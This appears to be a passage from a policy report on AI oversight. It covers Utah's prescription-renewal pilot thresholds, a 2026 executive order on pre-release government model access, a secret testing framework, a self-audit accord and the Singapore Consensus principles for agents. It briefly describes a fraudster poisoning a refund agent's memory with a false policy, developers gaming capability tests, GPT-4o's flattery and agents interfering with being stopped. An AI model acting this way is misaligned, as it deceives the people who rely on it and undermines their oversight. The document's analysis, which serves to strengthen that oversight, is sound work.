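According to Healthesystems, Utah's prescribing pilot has similar thresholds, at 250 patients and then a further 1,000. These determine when the state and the company might reduce physicians' checks, but each stage also needs a performance standard, such as no dangerous renewals and disagreement in fewer than 5% of cases.

Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After all 1,250 patients, with none found, it could still be as high as 0.24%. If the system then renewed one prescription each for 30,000 people, up to 72 of those renewals could be dangerous. In the actual record, physicians sometimes disagreed with the system, so the state first has to decide which disagreements count as failures.

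The state's AI policy office oversees the pilot, but the Medical Licensing Board, which asked for its suspension, may be better placed to judge it. Letting the AI office decide makes sense if the aim is to try things that existing rules would block. Still, the state could require the board's agreement before physicians stop checking renewals in advance, because patients lose the most protection at that step.

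### Government access before a release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US government access to some of the most capable AI models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft in May had asked for 90 days, and that many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models change so quickly.

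The order's threshold is based on what a model can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order has no criteria for choosing them. Developers remain free to release a model even if they hear during the 30-day access period that it is dangerous.

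Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a detailed framework. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the measures it would use for testing or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies had read it, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

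Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a test it had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who makes the decisions, how a developer can challenge them and what follows from a bad result. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a restricted release such as the GPT-5.6 preview followed a standard or was negotiated.

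The government's own testers are also in a weak position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the federal centre for testing AI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which might bring the centre more money but could make its findings less independent.

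Under a separate voluntary accord, signed by Trump and six companies on 29 September, the companies check themselves through four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditors must test. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules let it widen a release on weak evidence.

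Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasts this with other dangerous industries, where drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. The contrast is fair about who decides but less helpful about what they should decide, because the FDA can ask whether a drug works for one disease, while a general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses and may change again before a long trial ends.

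### Release criteria for AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a scientific document with no legal force, sets out ten principles for AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff from AI companies, government institutes and universities. One principle, "validated deployment", says that an organisation should have clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent. These criteria should depend on how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its setting is and what it can do.

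Bengio and colleagues divide the work between three groups. The agent's developer builds the tests. The organisation that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to allow, and under what conditions to increase or reduce it. Outside evaluators check that the agent meets the criteria in realistic conditions. Under this division, the refund shop would write down in advance what the agent must achieve before it can pay refunds alone, and someone other than the shop or its supplier would check the results. A small shop might struggle to afford an outside check, so the supplier could pay for one independent test that covers many similar customers.

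An agent's behavior can also change after the shop approves it, even if the model stays the same. Many agents remember earlier conversations, and a fraudster might persuade the refund agent to store a false note that managers now allow refunds without a receipt. The Consensus therefore recommends saving copies of an agent's memory so that staff can restore an earlier one, and monitoring the agent with tools that don't rely on its own reports.

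Another principle is that people must be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, and the agent must not be able to interfere. Reversal is the hardest part. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that staff can undo each group together, which would work better for stock records and draft emails than for payments the shop has already made.

For mental health, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as in clinical trials. Such a trial might have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

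The Consensus gives no numbers for any of this, so two companies could follow the same principle and set very different limits. Much of its advice on agents also draws on what developers say about their own practices, and it acknowledges that testing and deployment have fewer established methods than other stages of an agent's life. Other organisations could now copy Amazon Web Services, which recommends starting agents with mandatory human oversight and designing them to lose some autonomy automatically when the system detects a security problem. The refund agent, for example, could go back to needing a clerk's approval as soon as an alarm went off.
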